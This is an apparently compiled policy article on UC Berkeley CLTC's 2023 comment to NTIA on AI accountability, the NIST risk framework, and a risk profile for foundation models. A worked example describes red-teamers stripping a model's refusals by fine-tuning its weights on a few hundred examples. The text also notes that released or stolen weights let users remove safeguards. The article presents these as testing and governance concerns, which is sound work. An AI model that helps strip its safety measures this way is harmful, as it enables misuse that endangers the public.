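# UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the 2023 NTIA consultation on AI accountability

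## The consultation and the Berkeley group that answered it

AI accountability means requiring those who build or deploy artificial intelligence to show that it deserves trust, and to face consequences when it does not. By the spring of 2023, US agencies had published voluntary guidance on the subject, but Congress had passed no general law. On 13 April of that year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how such accountability ought to work. The AI Security Initiative, a research programme at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), responded in June. Its response covered AI risk management, foundation models (models trained on broad data at scale, which others can adapt to many tasks), and audits and disclosure. NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024.

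### What NTIA asked, and who replied

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions, which the public had until 12 June to answer. The questions were about assurance, meaning reliable evidence, given to people outside a company, that its AI system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. This evidence usually comes from audits, assessments and certifications. NTIA therefore asked which evaluations a company should carry out before and after it releases a system, what would make a certificate meaningful, whether government should require audits or licences, and which other industries' approaches were worth copying. It also asked how supposed accountability measures might hide or understate AI risks.

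New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms, and the EU's draft AI Act would require conformity assessments of certain high-risk tools before deployment.

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and could not turn any answer into a rule. It promised only to draw on the comments for a report. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, argued in its comment that since NTIA is not a regulator, it should concentrate on accountability that works through the market, such as the audits and certificates that companies pay for to win customers. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an adviser can still recommend regulation, and NTIA went on to do so. The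 most a commenter could hope for was a recommendation that Congress, a regulator or some other agency would still have to act on.

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments four days after the deadline. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports more than 1,440 distinct comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry and its trade associations sent about 48% of those 175, advocacy groups about 37%, and universities and other research bodies about 15%, or some 26 filings. The agency says one of its employees read every comment.

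### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Much of the consultation drew on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. This voluntary framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (establish where a system will operate and what could go wrong there), measure (test for those risks and track them) and manage (prioritize the risks and treat them). Each function breaks down into smaller items. *Comments on RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, by Fleisig, Jin and colleagues, quotes an item under "measure" that calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors, or at least in-house experts who did not build the system. A joint US–EU roadmap that NTIA cites describes the framework as neither a compliance mechanism nor a checklist for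 use in isolation. A company can follow it and still decide how much risk to tolerate. Because the text is general, NIST encourages "profiles", documents that adapt it to one kind of technology, sector or use. The Labor Department's disability office, for instance, was working with partners on a profile for employers who use AI in hiring.

### The Berkeley group and its comment

The comment's authors include Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman. Some months later, they and Brandie Nonnecke sent NIST a letter, *Response to NIST Request for Information*, about its duties under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Barrett signed as a visiting scholar at the AI Security Initiative, and Newman signed as the initiative's director and as co-director of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub. They probably held the same posts in June, though the letter doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show whether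 Nonnecke signed the NTIA comment.

NTIA knew of Newman's work before it opened the consultation. A footnote in its request for comment cites her *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness*, a CLTC white paper from January 2023 that maps 150 properties of trustworthy AI and builds on the NIST framework.

The comment belongs to docket NTIA-2023-0005. Without access to its text or the docket's index of commenters, this account cannot confirm the comment's exact date, length, full list of signatories or order of topics. Barrett and Newman's other publications, including the taxonomy and a profile for what they call general-purpose AI, are good evidence of what they thought in 2023 but much poorer evidence of what they told NTIA, since people who write to a government agency tend to pick the requests they think it can grant.

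### What NTIA concluded

The NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain with three links. Ellen P. Goodman was the report's principal author and wrote it with the agency's staff. In the first link, developers provide information by documenting their systems, disclosing facts about them and giving outsiders access. Evaluators such as auditors and red teams (testers who attack a system to find its flaws) then use that information to check the systems. Finally, courts, regulators and customers impose consequences based on the evaluators' findings.

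Her example is a policy that requires companies to disclose details of their training data and the limits of their models' performance. Disclosure helps hold companies to account only when a regulator can use it to open a case or a buyer can use it to choose another supplier.

From this chain the NTIA report derives eight recommendations to the federal government, in three groups.

| Group | Recommendation |
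|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Work with stakeholders on guidelines for AI audits and auditors |
| Guidance | 2. Improve standard disclosures, for example through model cards and AI "nutrition labels" |
| Guidance | 3. Recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI, and supplement them where needed |
| Support | 4. Pay for the people and tools that evaluation needs, including test data, computing power and standards work |
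| Support | 5. Fund research on testing, on evaluators' access to systems and on tracing where content came from |
| Regulatory requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Build capacity that cuts across sectors, such as registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits |
| Regulatory requirements | 8. Require federal suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance |

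The recommendations towards the bottom of the table are worded more firmly, though less firmly than the heading "regulatory requirements" suggests. Only the sixth could bind developers who sell nothing to the government, and it is qualified by the words "as needed". Goodman concedes that there are too few capable auditors to examine every high-risk system, so some requirements may have to wait. She also expects that requirements would help the auditing profession grow faster.

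### Whether NTIA cited the comment

NTIA's report credits commenters by name and page number in its footnotes, but no footnote mentions CLTC or the AI Security Initiative. The closest possible match is footnote 113, which cites page 20 of a "U.C. Berkeley Researchers Comment".

The citation to "Berkeley researchers" may refer to CLTC's filing, but NTIA's practice elsewhere makes this slightly less likely. When a research centre sent in a comment, Goodman generally cited it under the centre's name, as with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology or Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. She used "researchers" for a group of academics from Boston University and the University of Chicago. However, CLTC's letter to NIST ends with the names of individual scholars, and a clerk cataloguing a similar letter to NTIA could easily have listed it under "Berkeley researchers".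 The filing could also have come from another part of the university, since Fleisig and colleagues answered the same NIST request as Barrett and Newman on behalf of a separate Berkeley group that studies automated decision systems. The index of commenters, document NTIA-2023-0005-1452 in the docket, matches names to filings and would settle the question. Until someone checks it, this is only a possible citation of CLTC, and there are no certain ones.

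A low citation count means less than it might seem to. None of the three footnotes in the NTIA report's recommendations chapter cites a comment, so no recommendation is credited to a particular commenter. The report cites comments mostly in the earlier chapters, where Goodman weighs the arguments, and a few times in the glossary at the end.

### How to judge take-up

A commenter's request can have one of four outcomes in the NTIA report, and other people's comments illustrate each one.

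NTIA may cite the request and adopt it, as it did when 23 state and territory attorneys general asked for certification schemes to be open about how they evaluate systems. Goodman quotes their comment and says that NTIA agrees.

An agency may adopt a request without citing the person who made it. More than 90% of the organisations that commented stressed privacy and data protection, in nearly 160 filings. NTIA agreed, but named only 13 of those filings in its footnote on the point.

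GovAI, a research group on AI governance, wanted government to require outside audits of foundation models both before and after deployment. NTIA adopted a weaker version, recommending independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems as needed, and perhaps after a delay.

About 47% of the individual commenters, close to 600 people, objected to AI companies training their models on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. This was the most common complaint in the whole record, but the NTIA report contains almost nothing on intellectual property because Goodman left that subject to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office.

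Deciding which of the four applies is mostly a matter of careful reading, but for most requests the documents can't show whether the commenter *caused* the result. For example, NTIA endorsed the principle that companies should have to prove their AI systems trustworthy, instead of leaving the public to prove them harmful. But the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) opens with nearly the same demand, and Goodman quotes a version of it from a framework by three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC. If the Berkeley comment also contained that principle, the Berkeley group could truthfully say that NTIA had agreed with it, but so could all the others. The same problem arises with audits of foundation models. GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* argued for them in some detail and listed three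 things that auditors should test for (dangerous capabilities, alignment and truthfulness), and the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation group ARC both argued for mandatory tests of powerful models.

NTIA had built its request for comment around NIST's definition of trustworthy AI, so a commenter who recommended the NIST framework was recommending something the agency already used. In October 2023, between the comments and the report, the executive order gave NIST new work on testing and evaluation. NTIA's first recommendation, on guidelines for audits, explicitly includes that work. As an agency inside the administration, NTIA would probably have supported it whatever the public had written.

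Even a citation shows only that someone at NTIA found the passage useful. On licensing powerful models, Goodman cites OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety in favour and, in the next footnote, several start-up advocates and academics against. NTIA could not have followed the advice of both sides. Better evidence of influence would be a proposal that only the Berkeley authors had made and that the NTIA report credited to them. A distinctive phrase or an unusual detail would also help. Without the comment's text, the best place to look for either is in what Barrett and Newman published before March 2024.

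## Risk management and the NIST framework

Two of the Berkeley group's publications from this period deal with risk management: Jessica Newman's *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness* and the letter that Barrett and colleagues sent to NIST on 1 February 2024, eight weeks before NTIA published its report. Both are only indirect evidence of what the group asked of NTIA in June 2023.

The group knew the NIST framework well. By February 2024, its members had been answering NIST's requests for two and a half years, first while the agency drafted the framework and then during its follow-on work. Given that experience, they were likely to recommend that NTIA build on the framework.

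### The Taxonomy of Trustworthiness

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system works accurately and consistently, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, is open to scrutiny and has someone answerable for it, gives results that people can make sense of, protects privacy, and treats people fairly by keeping harmful bias in check. These characteristics are hard to act on as they stand, because an engineer told to make a system fair still has to work out what to check and when.

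Newman's Taxonomy divides the characteristics into narrower properties and links them to stages in a system's life. NIST's August 2022 draft of the framework had seven stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and training, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use, including effects on people who never chose to use the system.

A tool that ranks job applicants shows how this applies to data quality. The details of the example come from Goodman, not Newman. Data quality affects whether the tool is fair and whether it is valid, meaning that its top-ranked applicants turn out to be good at the job. The developer can do most about data quality while collecting and processing data, when it chooses whose records to train on. If it uses the records of the employer's existing staff, those people may not resemble applicants. The Institute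 for Workplace Equality warned NTIA that the two groups often differ, since existing staff have already been through a selection process. The developer should therefore compare the groups at this stage and record how they differ. An employer thinking of buying the tool needs that record to judge whether its own applicants resemble the training data. The developer should repeat the comparison during monitoring, since both applicants and jobs change. The Institute recommends adjusting the algorithm once there is enough data on the applicants who were hired.

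The employer in this example can refuse the tool or monitor it, but can't go back and collect different records. The Berkeley group wants risk management to start early for this reason. Barrett and colleagues told NIST that many safety and trustworthiness questions are best handled during design and early development. They argued that standards covering only the companies that deploy AI would miss privacy and security by design, data quality, and tests of a system's general capabilities and weaknesses.

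The group wanted NIST to provide voluntary standards for companies. It did not object to law as such, since in the same letter it called for criminal penalties for making sexual deepfakes of real people. But NIST can't pass laws, so it is unclear from the letter whether the group asked NTIA for binding rules on risk management.

According to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023), the Taxonomy was one of the few outside documents that NIST chose for its online resource centre, which connects the framework to how companies develop products. The annual report adds that several companies and government agencies have worked the Taxonomy into their own practices, but it doesn't name them, so this claim is hard to check.

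### Early stages and higher risks

NTIA ended up close to the Berkeley position on when risk management should begin. Some commenters had argued otherwise. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on the companies that deploy algorithms, because their decisions do most to determine the effect on society. Goodman holds both developers and deployers responsible. Developers make the crucial early choices and know things about their models that nobody else does, while deployers know the setting and may alter the model. Her report therefore calls for developers to tell deployers what a system is for and for deployers to report back on what it did.

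Berkeley may have made this request in its comment, and NTIA adopted it without crediting Berkeley. NTIA's footnotes on the subject credit others, including the evaluation group ARC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago. NTIA may not have needed persuading, since NIST's framework already covered the whole life of a system.

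NTIA also concluded that obligations should rise with risk, but too many commenters agreed for any one comment's influence to be traced. Goodman cites 20 comments in favour, from software trade associations, insurers, academics and a human rights project. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) also called for risk-based models, and for new rules only where existing law leaves gaps. Since business lobbies and human rights advocates both endorse the principle, it probably leaves open the hard part, which is deciding which systems count as high-risk.

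NTIA describes two ways to decide how much scrutiny an AI system should get. The first is based on use, so systems that affect people's rights or safety get more. The second is based on the model's capabilities, regardless of its intended use. The report also discusses a commenter's "baseline plus" idea, in which every system meets a minimum standard and riskier ones meet further requirements. It doesn't specify which systems count as high risk. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, told reporters that high risk would look different from one sector to the next, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Goodman points instead to draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. The draft listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety, and allowed exemptions depending on context.

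### What standards can do

The standards section of NTIA's report bears most directly on the NIST framework, and it is more sceptical than one might expect from a sister agency. Goodman starts with the shortage of agreed technical standards for evaluating AI, which hardly any commenter disputed. Without them, companies don't know what requirements they have to meet, and customers don't know how much weight to give a good result.

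Goodman then distinguishes requirements, which state what an organisation "shall" do, from guidelines, which state what it "should" do. A guideline may explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. This helps the guideline stay useful as technology changes, but it also means that following it doesn't prove a company's risks are under control. Goodman writes that separate legal or regulatory requirements are needed for that. She cites the NIST framework itself, which relies on laws and regulations for guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

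She also complains that industry dominates the writing of standards, that the official texts cost money, and that at least one was closed to outsiders during drafting. NTIA calculated that buying the standards commenters had cited from three international bodies would cost more than $1,700. These complaints matter because technical standards often contain political choices, which a committee of engineers has no special authority to make. The Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of a standard for testing bias, which may have to state how far a system's performance can vary by race or gender before it counts as biased.

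Goodman's remedies are modest: involve more people from outside industry, make the texts easier to obtain, find ways to align standards with public values, and have government write guidance where that would help. She also mentions that NIST has tested companies' facial recognition software and published the results since 2002. Those tests found that the accuracy of many products differed by race and gender. So at least some of the qualities on NIST's list can be measured if an agency has the money and patience to do it.

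Barrett and colleagues wanted standards for data quality, security and testing, and NTIA lists all three among the subjects on which commenters asked for standards. Almost anyone in the field would name these subjects, though. The Taxonomy has the most distinctive content of the Berkeley documents, but the section on standards doesn't cite it, although NTIA had cited it in its request for comment. NTIA's example there of how to make the NIST framework more specific is the Labor Department's work on hiring.

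### Recommendation 8 and government purchasing

The NTIA report comes closest to requiring risk management in its eighth recommendation, on federal suppliers, contractors and grantees. The governance it recommends for them includes standards and risk management practices that federal agencies recognise, but covers only the AI used for the contract or grant. Goodman expects the effect to spread, since a company that sets up a risk management process to win federal work may well use it for its other customers.

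The NIST framework is the obvious candidate, though the recommendation doesn't name it. In May 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the President, suggested that OMB could help agencies make sure their contractors had adopted the framework or something similar. That same month, Microsoft proposed that vendors of critical AI systems attest to following it. NTIA cites both proposals. If the Berkeley comment also asked for purchasing conditions, it was at most one of several sources to do so.

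The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity reports that its AI Security Initiative was interviewing Washington State employees about generative AI to help the state write guidelines for buying, using and assessing it. The project followed earlier work with California's technology department.

Recommendation 8 is compatible with two proposals that differ in what a supplier has to show. Under Microsoft's, the vendor vouches for itself. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted an agency to hire an independent evaluator when it bought an AI system, which would cost more but provide stronger evidence.

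### Can a voluntary framework hold anyone to account?

The main objection to the NIST framework is that a company can follow it faithfully and still do harm. Two lenders might both test their software and find that it wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from another, by two percentage points at the first lender and ten at the second. The first lender fixes the problem, while the second records it, decides that the gap is tolerable and carries on. Both have measured a risk, documented it and made a decision about it, and the framework sets no numerical limit that would distinguish them.

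The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) argues in general terms that accountability mechanisms will achieve nothing meaningful without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. In its comment to NTIA, the centre applied this objection to the NIST framework by name, arguing that a voluntary document doesn't give companies enough incentive to be accountable. Goodman also cites legal scholars who had made the same complaint about voluntary cybersecurity standards.

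Newman's Taxonomy doesn't answer this objection, and it wasn't really meant to. Its list makes data quality harder to overlook but doesn't specify how good the data has to be.

Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue mainly that AI changes quickly and its uses vary widely. An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is a long time in AI. A single rule would also have to cover products as different as self-driving cars and exam-marking software. Mastercard told NTIA that companies are best placed to balance competing goals. It gave the example of transparency, which can help criminals evade fraud detection if it goes too far. The American Legislative Exchange Council preferred voluntary codes and industry standards to regulation for emerging technology in general.

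These are good reasons to keep the methods flexible, but much weaker reasons to let each company decide how much harm is acceptable, particularly when the harm falls on other people. The two can be separated, as they are in financial reporting. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes and updates the accounting rules for American public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission recognises those rules as authoritative and keeps the power to set its own. A regulator could similarly use the NIST framework for measuring a risk, but set the limit itself for lending, hiring or medicine. Goodman's analysis of standards gives some support to this approach, though recommendation 8 adopts only part of it.

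### After the NTIA report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025. This cancelled the instructions behind much of NIST's newer work on testing but left the framework in place. Congress had told NIST to develop the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order.

The rules for federal agencies changed more. OMB issued its final guidance on 28 March 2024, the day after the NTIA report, and a memorandum on purchasing that September. In April 2025 it replaced both with memorandum M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. The new rules merge the old rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, for which agencies must follow minimum practices such as testing before deployment, impact assessments and continued monitoring. These rules affect suppliers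 through their contracts. But neither memorandum requires all suppliers to adopt the NIST framework, and rules on purchasing don't cover grantees. Recommendation 8 has therefore been only partly met, under an administration that had revoked the order NTIA was helping to carry out.

The federal government can use the same purchasing power for quite different ends. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for large language models, following an executive order Trump signed in July.

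The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The plan set no deadline for the revision; the current edition is on NIST's website. Deleting those references would shorten the list of harms the framework names. It's less clear how the change would affect the seventh characteristic, fairness with harmful bias managed, which the plan doesn't mention. The proposal wouldn't add measurable limits or make the framework compulsory.

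States have given NIST's guidance some legal weight. A company accused of violating a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 can cite its substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile as part of its defence.

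## Accountability for foundation models

A tool that ranks job applicants has one purpose, so its developer can at least list the ways it might go wrong. The developer of a large language model can't do this, because customers may use the same model to tutor children, summarise medical notes or write software, and some will use it for fraud. NIST's framework covers both products, but much of it is written for companies that know where their systems will operate.

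The Berkeley group's views on foundation models have to come from its other publications. In 2022, Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published guidance on managing catastrophic risks from AI. By the time of the June 2023 comment, they had also started on a profile for foundation models, since the finished profile came out that November and Barrett and colleagues told NIST that they spent more than a year developing and testing it.

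### Why these models need separate treatment

In their February 2024 letter to NIST, Barrett and colleagues argued that rules for particular industries and uses are not enough. Such rules, including those in the EU's draft AI Act, help a company that builds a medical chatbot but can miss the company that trained the underlying model. This upstream developer is often better placed to deal with emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviours that appear during training without anyone designing them.

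Scale is also a problem. If 200 products run on one model, a flaw in the model may show up in all of them at once, and each product's maker may think the fault is only in its own product.

Goodman accepts much of this reasoning. She finds that foundation models pose risks that cut across sectors, and doubts that every sector's regulator has the expertise to handle them. The information gap between developers and deployers and the shortage of evaluation standards may be especially serious for these models.

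The group did want binding rules for foundation models, at least after the profile was published. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, in Tech Policy Press, called for standards that include evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk. It also called for making those standards mandatory for developers and giving regulators the authority and money to enforce them.

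### How the Berkeley profile works

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), currently in version 1.1, is mainly for companies that develop the largest and most capable models, though companies that build on those models can use parts of it. It goes through the NIST framework entry by entry and adds instructions for developers of the largest models.

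In Map 1.5, for example, NIST asks an organisation to determine and document how much risk it will tolerate. A company could satisfy that with a paragraph describing its culture as cautious. Under the same entry, the Berkeley team asks the developer to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, and to check the model against them before going ahead.

The framework has more than 70 entries, and the team gives high priority to steps under about a dozen of them.

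| NIST entry | What the Berkeley team asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Take on the risk work for which it has better information or abilities than others in the supply chain |
| Map 1.1 | Identify likely uses, and foreseeable misuses |
| Map 1.5 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Map 5.1 | Work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
| Measure 1.1 | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses |
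| Measure 3.2 | Keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure |
| Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Reduce the risks, for example by scaling up gradually or releasing in stages |
| Govern 4.2 | Tell downstream developers, regulators and others about the risks it has found |
| Manage 1.1 | Review all these steps before each major decision to proceed |

Under Map 5.1, the developer has to consider harms that an ordinary product test would not catch, including the shared failures described above, dangerous behaviour that emerges in training, and deliberate misuse. Measure 3.2 is also relevant because a company that tracks only what it can measure will tend to leave out the worst cases, for which there is little or no data.

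The team's rules on release come under Manage 2.4, where NIST asks organisations to have a way of shutting down a system that misbehaves. A developer can do this while the model runs on its own servers. But once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it can't recall the copies. Barrett and colleagues told NIST that the developer also can't shut down systems other people build with the weights, and that malicious users can more easily remove the safeguards. The same is true if somebody steals the weights.

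They therefore want developers to release such models in stages. The developer first offers the model through a service it controls and waits to see whether substantial harms emerge. It publishes the weights only once it is confident enough that the risks are under control. The largest and most capable models should get the longest and most thorough testing, because their dangerous abilities may take time to discover. The letter doesn't specify how long the waiting period should be or how much confidence is enough.

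### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder is about to train a large language model. It hopes to sell access online and later publish the weights. The steps below come from the profile, but the company, tests and numbers are invented.

Alder first sets a threshold (Map 1.5). It is worried that the model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, so it plans a trial in which volunteers without specialist training attempt harmless laboratory planning tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Volunteers who have only a search engine complete 20% of the tasks. Before it has any results from the model, Alder decides that it will not release a model that raises this figure above 30%.

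It then lists likely uses and misuses (Map 1.1) and identifies those that could do severe harm (Map 5.1). The list includes pathogens and a coding error that the model might repeat in thousands of customers' programs.

The next step is testing (Measure 1.1). Alder trains a smaller version, finds nothing alarming and moves on to the full model. Volunteers with the full model complete 35% of the tasks, which is over the limit. Alder trains the model to refuse such requests, and the figure drops to 22%.

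Alder's red team also has a copy of the weights. The testers remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, meaning training the finished model further, on a few hundred examples, and the volunteers are back at 35%. Without this test, Alder might conclude that the model was safe to release in any form. Goodman quotes a similar point from the evaluation group ARC, which said in its comment to NTIA that testing a system only under the terms of its intended use is insufficient and that testers also need to try fine-tuning.

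Under Manage 1.1, Alder must decide whether to offer the model online and whether to publish its weights. Online access passes because customers can't access the weights and Alder can monitor for attempts to bypass the model's refusals, but publishing the weights fails. Under Manage 2.4, Alder releases the model online and withholds the weights, and it would need new evidence or better safeguards before publishing them.

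Some risk remains that the trial couldn't measure. For instance, volunteers may be less persistent than a real attacker. Alder records this and looks for better tests (Measure 3.2). It also tells its customers what it tested and where the refusals are weak (Govern 4.2). A customer building a biology tutor for schools can then add its own filter.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the 30% threshold itself. Like the second lender in the previous section, a competitor with the same results could choose 40%, publish its model's weights and still have followed every step. The mandatory standards the team called for, with criteria for unacceptable risk, would close that gap. In February 2025, several team members published a paper that moved towards such criteria by recommending how to set "intolerable risk" thresholds, including for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks.

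### Who should be responsible

Under the profile (Govern 2.1), each company should handle the risks it is best able to understand or reduce. In the example, Alder has to test whether the model helps with pathogens, since the tutoring company has neither the staff nor the access to do so. The tutoring company has to check whether the answers suit 14-year-olds, because Alder doesn't know who the pupils are.

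Goodman also assigns duties to both developers and deployers, but notes that the roles can shift. A deployer that fine-tunes a model becomes a developer of the resulting system, and its changes may make the model safer or more dangerous. To address deepfakes, for example, the original developer of an image generator needs to know about later adaptations and harmful incidents.

The Center for Data Innovation argues for overseeing deployers rather than developers because harm depends on use. This argument has some force. A language model can write a letter of condolence or a fraudulent letter, and the developer cannot know in advance which one a customer will want. Salesforce told NTIA that it often sells general, customisable tools and that only the customer knows how risky a particular use will be. Another concern is the cost to small companies. From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI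 Regulation* criticises NTIA for putting duties on every stage of development, and argues that a narrower approach would deal with the vast majority of the harms NTIA identified and spare much of the start-up ecosystem.

According to From the New World, NTIA's case rests mainly on the fact that developers at different stages have different information. Goodman also writes that developers may be best placed to manage certain risks, which could justify regulating them beyond a duty to share information. For example, the tutoring company could know everything about Alder's training data and still be unable to change it.

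The argument for focusing on deployers works best for harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring, where an employer chooses the tool and acts on its rankings. It works badly for deliberate misuse, because when a criminal uses a model directly, the only deployer to regulate is the developer, if the model runs on its servers, or the criminal. Some duty on the developer is hard to avoid in those cases, though it need not apply to every start-up that trains a small model.

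### Testing before release

NTIA's version of such a duty depends on a model's capability. Goodman reports proposals that highly capable models should need certification before release, or that developers should disclose the models' capabilities to government. Anthropic suggested that companies tell regulators confidentially about large training runs. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, proposed certification covering information security, safety culture and technical safety. Hendrycks also co-wrote the Berkeley profile, so some of its ideas may have reached NTIA through this proposal, even if the Berkeley comment did not include them.

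A few commenters thought release was too late to begin. SaferAI, a French non-profit, wanted most risk assessment to happen before training, because general-purpose systems are expensive to train and can be dangerous during training. That would have been difficult for Alder, which could measure its model's effect on volunteers only after training it. Testing a smaller version first partly solves this, but it can miss abilities that appear only at full size.

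NTIA settled on a limited position. Goodman writes that companies should not deploy some models until outsiders have evaluated them, and recommendation 6 provides for evaluation before and after release. She doesn't specify how capable a model must be to require this. She also takes seriously the warning that licences could protect large companies from new competitors.

The Berkeley profile and the NTIA report are reasonably compatible. Under the profile, the developer decides whether to proceed, and independent audits are one of several ways to reduce risk. Under the NTIA report's recommendation 6, a government agency could require an outside evaluation. Biden's executive order had required developers of certain models more capable than any yet released to report to the government, a weaker duty that lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

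### Liability along the supply chain

Recommendation 3, on liability rules, deals with harm that has already happened. Goodman wants it to help settle who is responsible at each point between the developer and the final user.

Suppose the tutoring company in the example had obtained Alder's weights and accidentally weakened the model's refusals while fine-tuning it to be more talkative. A pupil then follows the model's instructions for an experiment and is hurt. Alder could argue that its own version would have refused, while the tutoring company could argue that Alder never warned it how fragile the refusals were. The pupil's family would have trouble proving either claim, since the evidence is in the two companies' records. Goodman connects liability to documentation partly because people harmed by AI often can't show, or don't even know, that a system caused the harm.

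Commenters disagreed about how to divide responsibility for harm. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted laws making AI labs, providers and users jointly responsible, and compared them to polluters who pay for the damage they cause. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, would assign liability to whoever is best placed to prevent or reduce the harm. This is close to the Berkeley rule for dividing risk management.

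Goodman doesn't choose between them. She considers the design of AI liability largely beyond the scope of her report and expects courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out. Recommendation 3 therefore only calls for further recommendations, and none of the other seven is as weak on a subject of comparable importance. Senator Dick Durbin had urged NTIA to resist any exemption from liability for AI companies. In September 2025, he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability to AI systems. The European Commission, by contrast, abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability that year.

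### Models with open weights

NTIA left models with openly available weights to a separate inquiry, which Biden's order required. In February, NTIA (2024) asked for comments for a report to the President on the benefits and risks of these models. The comments were due on 27 March, the day NTIA published its accountability report. Alan Davidson told reporters that the two projects were related, according to Axios.

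The separation was convenient for NTIA but left a gap in the accountability report. Deployers can send information back to a developer only if they have some relationship with that developer, and someone who downloads a model anonymously may have none.

Barrett and colleagues thought that openness had real benefits, such as letting more people examine a model, and did not ask for a ban. But they thought developers could get many of these benefits by other means, including publishing smaller and less capable models. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA's advice would allow a developer to publish immediately, whereas the Berkeley team wanted developers to release the model in a controlled form first.

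### NIST's profile and the later Berkeley work

NIST published its own profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. It suggests about 200 actions and covers 12 risks, such as false but confident answers, help with weapons and problems inherited from suppliers' components. It is for a wider audience than the Berkeley profile, including organisations that only use generative AI.

The Berkeley team tried to influence NIST's guidance on generative AI. Barrett and colleagues contributed to the agency's working group on the subject, and in February 2024 they recommended their own profile to NIST as a resource. Like that profile, NIST's guidance suggests minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a system, and a plan for halting work on one that poses unacceptable risk. But both teams were adapting the same framework, which already called for organisations to stop when risks become unacceptable,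 and NIST's working group had more than 2,500 members. The overlap therefore doesn't establish whether Berkeley influenced the guidance.

The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, included the Berkeley profile in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The center also reports endorsements from industry, government and civil society but does not name the endorsers. Endorsing the profile is much easier for a company than holding back a model, so endorsements are poor evidence that developers follow the profile when it matters.

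Version 1.1 appeared in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes it as the first annual update. The team also published a quick guide and a companion document that applies the profile retrospectively to existing models.

In February 2026, the center added a separate profile for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Agents complicate the division of work between developers and deployers because the deployer decides which files, accounts and payment systems an agent can reach, but the developer's training strongly influences what it does with them.

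## Audits and disclosure

Alder, the invented developer in the previous section, tested its own model, set its own limit and reported its own results. In an audit, someone outside the company would check those results. Disclosure rules would let customers, regulators and the public see them.

The Berkeley group's call for mandatory standards shows that it favoured some form of outside pressure. But the call doesn't show who the group thought should audit an AI company, how often, against which criteria or with what access, and any claim about what the June 2023 comment said on these questions would be a guess.

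### Model cards and their readers

Footnote 113 of the NTIA report is the passage most likely to draw on the comment. In it, Goodman quotes unidentified "U.C. Berkeley Researchers" on the documents AI companies publish about their models. The researchers call long model cards, system cards and audit results "incredibly important", but add that these don't serve users or the people and communities that AI affects.

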